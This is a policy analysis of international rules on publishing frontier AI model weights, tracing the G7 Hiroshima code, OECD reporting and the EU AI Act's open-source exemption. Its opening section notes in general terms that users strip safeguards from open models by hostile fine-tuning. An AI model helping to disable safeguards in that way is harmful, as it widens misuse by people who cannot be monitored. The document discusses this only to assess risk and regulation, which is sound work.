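# Middle powers, open weights and international rules on releasing frontier AI models

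## Open weights, middle powers and rules on release

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, billions of them in a large model, and they determine how it responds to requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and change the model without asking the company that trained it. Many governments outside the United States and China welcome this. Some researchers and officials want international rules on when a developer may publish the weights of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. These aims can conflict. We need to examine the record of each negotiation to determine whether they have, and whether supporters of open weights have kept such rules out of international texts or weakened them.

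### What publication does

Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. Openness comes in degrees, and the G7 has its own typology of openness. The weights matter most for rules on release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they are the product of the costly training run and the part a user needs to repurpose a model. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

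A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Moonshot could then ask hosting sites to remove the files, which would stop casual users, but anyone who had saved a copy could still run it or post it again. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can patch it, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. It can also release the weights later. A rule on release must therefore apply before publication to be effective.

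The other difficulty is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse certain requests and also runs filters and monitoring around it. Someone running downloaded weights can leave out the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A user can do this with examples of compliance with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which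 harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's refusals.

Developers can partly protect open-weight models against hostile fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts contributed to, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing it than adding defences later, though this may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models, released in August 2025, stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after hostile fine-tuning. It remains uncertain how well such defences would hold against a determined attacker.

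The main risk of open weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is misuse, because more people get dangerous capabilities and nobody can monitor how they use them. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Flaws spread into every product built on the model, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain. They also find no substantial evidence that open release worsens the risk of humans losing control of AI. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but they warned against mistaking that for safety. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for policymakers, treats biological and chemical misuse as possible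 but uncertain.

The benefits are easier to observe. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let a university, a small company or a ministry start from a finished one. They can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and run it on their own machines so patient records stay on site. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and do safety research that requires direct access to the weights. Security teams can run the model on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities before attackers do.

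The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this judgment but omit the condition, and much of the disagreement is over whether frontier models meet it. A common approach is to assess marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and tools that already exist. That addition may be small if a closed service already sells the capability. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one, which the OECD calls the "boiling frog" effect. The 2026 safety report estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so these increases come quickly.

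### Who the middle powers are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction, regardless of wealth, that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its regional standing or its part in making rules. The sample ranges from France, Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Peru, and includes the European Union as a separate jurisdiction.

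France and Canada only just qualify as middle powers, because each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models: Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues define a frontier developer using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which is 10²⁶ computing operations in training. By outside estimates, both companies were below it on 30 July 2026, but one large training run could change that. A limit on publishing weights might also one day restrict a French or Canadian company, a risk that Kenya and Peru do not face.

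Schwab and colleagues read 101 domestic laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from these twenty jurisdictions, and coded provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions in force, and the EU and Brazil together have more than half of those that exist. Most of the binding rules apply to platforms, courts, deployers and other bodies that regulators already supervised.

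Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those impose duties on model developers: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. (According to the paper's abstract, no such duty exists outside the EU, although the paper's own count includes South Korea's.) Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

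A government that hosts no frontier developer has none to license at home, so it regulates the companies within its reach. Having few binding rules for model developers therefore need not mean that a government is reluctant to burden them. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place mandatory duties on model providers, though none has passed. The mapping also leaves out voluntary international texts, and none of its four subjects is the publication of weights as such. It shows how little binding law on model developers these states could bring to a negotiation, but not what they said in one.

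Several governments have taken a position on openness. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that his country chose Google's open-weight model Gemma for its national language model because sovereignty "means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". France, home of Mistral, is among the leading developers of open-weight models, along with the United States and China. It co-chaired the February 2025 Paris AI summit with India, and the summit's declaration endorsed open-source AI. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland all have national model projects that build on Mistral's weights, according to the newsletter *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. These governments have overlapping reasons, including cheaper adoption, support for local languages, control over sensitive data, freedom from a single supplier,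 and some influence over a technology that others build. Fear of being cut off is a newer reason. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews, in *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026), reports a commentary in which Mozilla's president points to the alarm abroad after Washington suspended access to the model Mythos, and to Canada's part in an emerging "open-source path" for middle powers.

Open weights do not make a country self-sufficient. Chatham House, the London think tank, considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence. According to the Tony Blair Institute, Chinese models recently made up 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically swaps one dependency for another. Relying on foreign models gives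 middle powers a plausible motive to resist limits on release, because a limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would reduce what they can download. Others have motives too, and an August 2026 letter on Microsoft's website presents the case for open weights as a case for American leadership.

### Four kinds of provision

Arguments about who opposed what often go wrong because people treat four kinds of text as one. The sentences in the table are invented.

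| Kind of text | What it might look like in a treaty | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on publishing weights | "No Party shall permit the publication of weights of a model that gives substantial help in making biological weapons." | Offer the model through its own servers |
| Weight-security provision | "Developers shall protect unpublished weights against theft by criminal groups and foreign states." | Publish the same weights on purpose |
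| Risk threshold | "Developers shall not release a model able to carry out a major cyberattack unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable." | Publish any model below the line, or one above it whose safeguards hold |
| Duty to test or disclose | "Developers shall test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results to the national authority." | Publish whatever the results |

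A release provision is any rule or pledge on whether, when or under what conditions a developer may publish weights. Readers most often confuse it with weight security, since both concern how weights become available to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses theft and leaks separately, in their own box. A government can consistently want strong protection for unpublished weights and complete freedom to publish.

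Risk thresholds are harder to classify. They formally apply to both open and closed models, but if a text allows a dangerous model to be released only with working safeguards, and users can remove those safeguards from downloaded weights, the threshold may amount to a limit on publishing weights without mentioning them. Tse and colleagues accept part of this reasoning and argue that open-weight models need more conservative triggers than closed ones. They also observe that nobody has yet articulated thresholds specific to open weights. Computing thresholds, by contrast, determine which developers have a duty, not which models may be released. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and South Korea uses 10²⁶ together with two further conditions.

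### Telling influence from silence

To establish that a government blocked or diluted a rule on release, four questions need an answer for each text:

1. Did anyone propose a release provision?
2. Who opposed it?
3. Did the text change?
4. Would the provision have survived without that opposition?

Blocking means that the proposed provision never entered the text. Dilution means that it entered in a weaker form, with exemptions, vaguer wording or a lower legal status. It is harder to show that a state was pivotal, meaning that a change in its position would have changed the outcome. A middle power that objected alongside the United States may not have affected the outcome, however sincere or forceful its objection. If two middle powers objected and either objection would have been enough, neither state was pivotal alone, but the two were pivotal together.

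Successive drafts are the best evidence because they show what was proposed and when it was removed. They rarely show why, unless delegations marked their own amendments. Participants' accounts can explain why and identify who was responsible, but negotiators remember selectively and some have a reputation to protect, so an account is stronger evidence when someone from another delegation corroborates it. Public positions are much weaker evidence than either, because they show what a government favoured, and governments favour many things they never defend in negotiations.

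Silence in the final text is the weakest evidence, because nobody may have raised the subject, the host may have dropped it to save time, a large power may have refused it, or the drafters may have thought that a clause on risk thresholds already covered it. Schwab and colleagues had a similar problem with national law. They recorded an absence only after completing a set search of primary sources, and they allow that a better search might overturn it. Their mapping has no provision for South Africa, but the country's statute book alone would not reveal that the government had a draft national AI policy and withdrew it in April 2026. Relying on the finished documents would also be misleading in Japan, where the instruments are formally non-binding and only an interview revealed that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

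The test can miss some objections. Experienced drafters leave out what they expect a government to refuse, so an objection that everyone foresaw may leave no trace in the drafts. Only participants can confirm that this happened. Without their testimony, the fair conclusion is that an objection has not been shown, which does not rule it out.

Adoption by consensus makes all this harder to interpret. A text passes without a vote if no participant objects strongly enough to stop it. In principle this gives every state a veto, including those with little or no AI industry, and the wording drifts towards what the least willing participant will accept. In practice a state that objects loses goodwill, and the chair, who usually holds the draft, can offer it a softer verb or a concession on another subject. No tally records who gave way. The veto is also weaker when the other states care less about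 having everyone agree. At a summit that issues a voluntary declaration, they can go ahead without the objector, as they did in Paris in 2025, when the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign and Özcan and colleagues counted 64 signatories.

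## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Six of the seven members are middle powers (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). The European Union also takes part, but China does not. The middle powers were numerous enough to keep a limit on publishing weights out of the code if they wanted to. The code contains no such limit, but there is no public sign that anyone proposed one, and the wording that leaves publication to the developer came from the US government.

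### Five months of drafting

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The EU and the United States started a parallel effort almost immediately. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, met American ministers on 31 May and promised a draft code "within the next weeks". The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reports that she wanted a voluntary code to provide safeguards while legislators worked on new laws.

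On 21 July President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, covering areas such as testing, security and watermarks, and says the administration will work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the administration had consulted twenty governments, including all the other G7 countries, and wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's work in the G7.

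The American list had influenced the G7's work by September. At their meeting on 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) named ten things that principles for developers could include. Most of them match the July commitments, including public reports on a model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". In early October, Deutsch and Nardelli reported in Bloomberg's *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* that the United States had been pushing the other members to adopt its commitments. Negotiators reached a basic agreement on 9 October at an informal meeting in Kyoto, according to Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023). The members agreed on the code itself while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States to coordinate AI policy with the Americans, according to Table.Media's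 *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023).

The dispute reported in the press was about monitoring. People familiar with the talks told Deutsch and Nardelli that the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the rules, while the United States opposed any oversight. As a compromise, the G7 promised to develop monitoring proposals later, in consultation with the OECD and others. This account of the dispute rests on anonymous sources in a single report, but there is even less evidence of a dispute over open weights, which the report does not mention.

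The EU also had to consider its own AI Act, which was then in its final negotiations. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* describes the voluntary code as an international complement to the Act's binding rules.

Japan's aims are harder to separate from its role as chair. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post grouped Japan with the United States as taking a more hands-off approach than the EU. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) finds that the code aligns closely with the members' existing policies, as one would expect if the chair wanted terms everyone could accept. Japan then worked to recruit supporters. The Friends Group of governments, which it launched in May 2024, grew from 49 members to 66 by March 2026, according to CAIDP's count. Japan's governing party had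 raised the idea of a law for advanced foundation models in February 2024, so the country's preference for voluntary rules was not absolute. Nothing in this record shows what Japan thought about publishing weights.

There is even less evidence about France and the United Kingdom, as the press accounts report no separate demand from either. France negotiated in its own name and was also a member of the EU. The endorsement of open-source AI at the 2025 Paris summit is not evidence of what the French delegation asked for two years earlier. The British government was about to host its own AI safety summit.

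### What a developer has to do before release

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a preamble and eleven actions. Under Action 1, developers should test their systems throughout development, particularly before deployment, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The testing methods should include ones such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The listed dangers include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Developers should then reduce the risks they find so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks".

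This is a duty to test, and a developer of open-weight models can meet it by testing a model before releasing its weights. No test result automatically stops a release. Action 3 comes a little closer to setting such a limit. It says developers should publish the results of red-teaming done to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which implies that a model might be unfit. The code lets the developer decide what to do in that case.

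Open-weight developers would find Action 2 harder to follow. It calls for developers to monitor for misuse after deployment and act on what they find, but a company cannot monitor a model that runs on other people's machines. The qualification "as and when appropriate" gives such a company grounds for not doing so. The code has no exemption for open models and never mentions them.

Action 6 covers security, and three of its sentences concern weights. The first lists weights, algorithms, servers and datasets among the things developers may secure. The second recommends storing and working with weights in a secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access. The third calls for a programme to detect insider threats and gives limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as an example.

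Read alone, the sentence on storage could be a problem for open-weight developers, because it covers the weights of all advanced systems, and weights on a public download site are not in a secure environment with limited access. Its stated purpose removes most of the difficulty. A release is unsanctioned when someone makes it without authority, such as a thief or an angry employee, and the code names no authority outside the company that could grant or refuse permission. A company that chooses to publish its weights has therefore sanctioned the release and authorised everyone's access. The sentence on insider threats fits this reading, because it concerns unreleased weights, and weights are no longer unreleased once the company publishes them. Action 6 is therefore a weight-security provision, and a company can comply with it fully and later publish the same weights.

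### Whether the general ban reaches open release

The preamble could still imply a limit on publication. It contains a general ban with a risk threshold: organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that, among other things, "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights".

There is a good argument that the ban covers publishing weights. The code does not define deployment, but it would be odd if the ban applied to a company that offers a model through its own servers but not to one that gives the model to everyone. The ban also concerns how a developer deploys a system, so the same model could be acceptable behind a company's filters and unacceptable as a download. If tests show that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes its refusals, then on an ordinary reading of the code its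 developer should not publish the weights.

The ban covers open release in principle but does very little to constrain it in practice. The code gives no measure of when a risk becomes substantial, and it is unclear how a "substantial" risk in the preamble relates to an "unreasonable" one in Action 1. No outside body makes the judgment, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions about publishing, and both could claim to follow the code. Since the code is voluntary, a company could also ignore the ban altogether.

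The G7 leaders adopted a shorter set of guiding principles on the same day as the code, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The principles contain nearly the same ban, but they cover deploying systems in a way that would "enable criminal misuse", where the code has "promote criminal misuse". A company can enable crime by publishing a capable model's weights without wanting anyone to commit one, whereas promoting crime suggests some encouragement. If a government asked for the weaker verb, "promote", that was a small dilution, but it may equally have been an editor's choice. No public account explains it. Both documents include the clause on substantial risks, so the weaker verb would not free a developer from the rest of the ban.

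### The October draft

A draft of the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* leaked in October 2023, and Table.Media hosts a copy. It is visibly unfinished, as one sentence contains both "this AI technology" and its replacement, "these technologies". The G7 also released a draft officially. The European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* shows that ministers had approved a draft for consultation by 13 October. The law firm Covington summarised the official draft, and the clause on weights matches the one in the leaked draft.

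With the White House commitments and the ministers' list from September, this gives five public texts to compare. All the dates are in 2023.

| Text | On the security of weights | On the decision to publish |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July | Protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights; give access only to staff who need it; store weights securely against "unsanctioned release" | Nothing |
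| Ministers' list of possible principles, 7 September | General cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, without mention of weights | Nothing |
| Draft guiding principles, October | Security controls may include securing weights, algorithms and servers | Nothing |
| Final guiding principles, 30 October | As in the draft, with datasets added | Nothing |
| Code of conduct, 30 October | As in the final principles, plus secure storage, limited access and insider-threat detection | Nothing |

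The clause on weights in the principles barely changed between the October draft and the final version. The drafters added datasets and corrected the grammar. The draft contained no limit on publication, so they did not remove one in those last weeks.

The leak cannot show the same for the code. The principles have a sentence or two of explanation under most headings, and the detailed clauses on storage and access appear only in the code. A delegation could have proposed a limit on publishing weights in a draft of the code and failed to win support for it without leaving any trace in the principles. The leak also does not cover anything that negotiators discarded before October. No earlier draft with a release provision is public, and neither is any draft of the code. The available evidence therefore does not show that anyone proposed a release provision, which is the first question about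 blocking.

The final text lost one substantive provision from item 11 of the draft, which asked developers to commit to safeguards on several kinds of training data, including "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". Covington's summary also includes this provision, so it was still there when the consultation opened on 13 October, but it was gone by 30 October. The final principles and the code instead cover data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property, and the heading no longer includes the word "audits".

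This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because filtered training data is one of the few protections that remain after a model is published. The G7 thus weakened a provision that could have made open release safer, although the provision would not have limited release, since a developer could have filtered its data and then published the model. It is unknown which government or company wanted the change. The consultation lasted only a week, and objections from companies with valuable training data are as plausible a cause as any government's support for open weights.

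### Where "proprietary and unreleased" came from

The phrase appeared in the White House commitments more than three months before the G7 adopted it. The code also shares a run of twenty consecutive words on insider-threat detection with the White House text, and its sentence on storage closely follows the American one, including the words "unsanctioned release". Outside Action 6, the code's item on hacking risks repeats the American reminder that such capabilities may also be useful for defence. The borrowing also left wording that doesn't fit the code. In several places "organizations commit" to do things, as the seven companies had in the White House text, but the code is guidance for organisations that may have promised nothing.

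The G7 added unauthorised access to the American text as a second danger, alongside unsanctioned release. It dropped the rule that only employees whose jobs require it should have access to the weights, and kept limiting access to unreleased weights only as an example of good practice. If anything, this loosened the provision on theft. Neither version restricted what a company could publish.

The closest thing to a release provision in this history is also American. According to the fact sheet in AGORA, the seven companies agreed that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The first condition is about leaks, and the second would require a company to consider security before it publishes weights, though not to reach any particular conclusion. The sentence appears in neither the commitments themselves nor the public G7 texts. This would be a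 modest case of blocking if one government had tried to carry the sentence over and another had refused, but there is no evidence that either happened.

This evidence refutes the claim that middle powers inserted "proprietary and unreleased" into the code to protect open models. They accepted wording that the American government had already agreed with American companies and was urging the middle powers to adopt. One of those companies was Meta, which publishes weights and would have had to sign any limit on publication.

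The more modest claim that the middle powers were content with the wording still stands. They may have helped shape it, since the White House consulted twenty governments before announcing the commitments, but those governments' comments are not public. It is hard to see how the middle powers could have decided the outcome. The American text would still have left publication to the developer if every middle power in the G7 had been indifferent to open weights. Even if they had all wanted a limit, they would have had to persuade Washington to abandon a deal it had just made at home. Companies used the same phrase again in the commitments they made at Seoul in May 2024.

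### Reporting to the OECD

After disagreement over monitoring, the G7 settled on voluntary reports, although the EU had wanted someone to check compliance and name offenders. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways of tracking whether companies applied the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in a pilot that summer, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations describe their own practices on a public website.

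The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* follows the code's eleven actions and includes questions on risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them. It warns on its list of submitted reports that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency. The OECD (2026) simplified the form for small and medium-sized companies and added material on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also began to sort respondents into model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each answers questions relevant to its role. These categories do not depend on whether a developer publishes its weights, so an open-weight developer reports as a model developer like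 any other. The OECD mentions no special treatment for open-weight developers in its account of the changes. The G7 addressed openness in a separate text that year.

The new version did more to widen participation than to increase scrutiny. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor the application of the G7 Hiroshima AI* lists thirteen companies as committed at the February 2025 launch, all of them American or Japanese. The first version eventually drew 25 reports. Another 35 are dated October and November 2026, including ten from France, one of them from the Paris transport operator RATP. Most of these organisations use or adapt AI models and will never have to decide whether to publish the weights of a frontier model.

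Some of the larger respondents do have to decide whether to publish model weights. OpenAI first reported in April 2025, before it released its open-weight models that August, so its second report, from October 2026, is the first that could explain that decision. Google, which publishes the weights of its Gemma models, was also among the early respondents, and Cohere joined in October 2026. These companies can describe how they decide what to publish, but they don't need anyone's approval, and readers have only the companies' own accounts of how they decided. The reports are therefore useful for learning a company's stated policy, but they are weak evidence of how it behaved when deciding whether to release a model.

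Several of the most important open-weight developers have not reported. Meta has not filed a report and is not among the more than fifty organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file one. Mistral AI did pledge, but no report from it had appeared by 30 November 2026. No Chinese organisation has reported either, although Chinese models account for a large share of new open-model adoption. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* restricts participation to organisations from jurisdictions that meet certain conditions, so some organisations may be missing because they are ineligible. That restriction does not explain why Meta and Mistral have not reported, since both are based in G7 countries.

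## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and governments and companies fought over it openly, so it offers firmer evidence of middle-power influence than the G7 code does. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 adopted that code, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for developers of large models with codes of conduct based on the G7 principles. They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act separately exempts some open-source models from some duties. The three governments did not ask for this exemption in their joint paper, and it does not cover the most powerful models.

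### The joint paper

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to agree on the Act. The original 2021 proposal mostly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Parliament voted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for models that can serve many purposes. Spain, which held the Council presidency, then looked for a compromise that would put heavier duties on the most powerful models.

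In November France and Germany led a push to withdraw that plan. They argued that it would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

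They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to produce a model card listing a model's number of parameters, intended use, limitations, and results from bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and the authorities would make suspected violations public, much as the EU had wanted in the G7. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem.

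The three governments also opposed two tiers of duties, although the heavier tier would have applied mainly to American companies. The Decoder reports that they thought customers might trust smaller European suppliers less if only the large providers had to follow the rules.

The joint paper does not discuss open source or weights, and it uses "openness" only once, about digital markets. The three governments wanted a model card for every foundation model, with no exception for open ones. The paper is good evidence that they opposed binding duties, but it does not provide any evidence that they sought special treatment for open models.

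### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

In November 2023, Mistral was seven months old and opposed any rules for foundation models in the Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. The German company Aleph Alpha wanted the law to cover applications of AI models but not the models themselves, according to lobbying papers described by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha's representatives met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November. The joint paper also called for the law to cover applications, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, defended it on those grounds to Reuters (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023).

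Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups had a decisive influence. The meetings and the matching positions show that they had access, but ministers who wanted a national AI industry might have reached the same position without much persuasion. Better evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron alongside Mistral. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next.

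American companies also lobbied for lighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a campaign by large technology companies, with support from major member states, to limit the rules on foundation models. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the AI Act negotiations noticed American lobbying fade towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for all the companies. European start-ups may have been more persuasive, but their position also suited their largest American competitors.

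### The December deal

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, that included the two tiers the three governments had opposed. Every developer of a general-purpose model, the Act's final term for a foundation model, has duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have safety duties. These duties are all binding, and the Commission can fine developers who break them.

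The basic tier was much lighter than Parliament had wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dropped duties included checks on fundamental rights. Both start-ups were satisfied. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha pointed to "significant improvements on the finish line".

Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act exempted open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption. The following month, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations that depend on open development asked legislators for lighter treatment of open-source models. The final Act extended the exemption to general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier. It is less clear who secured that change in the last weeks. France had an obvious interest in it because of Mistral, but many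 universities, non-profits and American companies had an obvious interest too.

### Which duties open models escape

Under Article 53, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, all developers of general-purpose models have four main duties:

1. keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
2. give information to companies that build products on the model;
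3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two obligations. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Many open-weight models do not qualify. Research-only licences are too restrictive, and the Commission's guidelines also exclude models that the developer monetises.

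The reasoning is in Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. An open release already provides much of the transparency that the first two duties are meant to ensure. The other two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright. Openness also does not by itself reduce the danger of a very capable model, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

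### How the compute presumption works

A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

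The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for classifying a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. By this estimate, training a small open-source model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, which is enough to make it a general-purpose model but only a fiftieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Training a very large one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over that threshold. The table compares the duties of the providers of these two models with those for a closed model the same size as the small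 one.

| Duty | Small closed model | Small open-source model | Very large open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, and assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
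| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes |

Below the threshold, an open-source developer is spared some paperwork. Above it, openness makes no difference to which duties apply.

Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, though. DeepSeek's open-weight model V3, released in December 2024, was competitive with leading closed models at the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The safety duties would apply to such a model only if the Commission designated it.

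### Open release in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how developers should carry out their duties. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

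The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and comes closer to a release provision than anything in the G7 code. A developer must set criteria for acceptable risk and put a model on the market only if the model meets them. The developer's safeguards must be robust enough for the way it plans to release the model, including against hostile fine-tuning. The chapter lists holding back the weights at first as an example of a safeguard. A developer whose model would fail these tests if released openly could therefore not publish the weights, but could still offer the model through its own servers.

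The developer sets the criteria itself, as in the G7 code, but here the Commission can question its judgment and fine it for breaching the underlying legal duty to reduce systemic risks. The chapter's rules on protecting weights from theft stop applying once the developer publishes the weights.

The European Commission lists many signatories from middle powers, including Mistral and Linagora from France, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy, and Cohere from Canada. The safety chapter has little practical effect on most of them because they do not train models near the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (2025) that Aleph Alpha planned to sign only the other two chapters, after moving away from developing frontier models.

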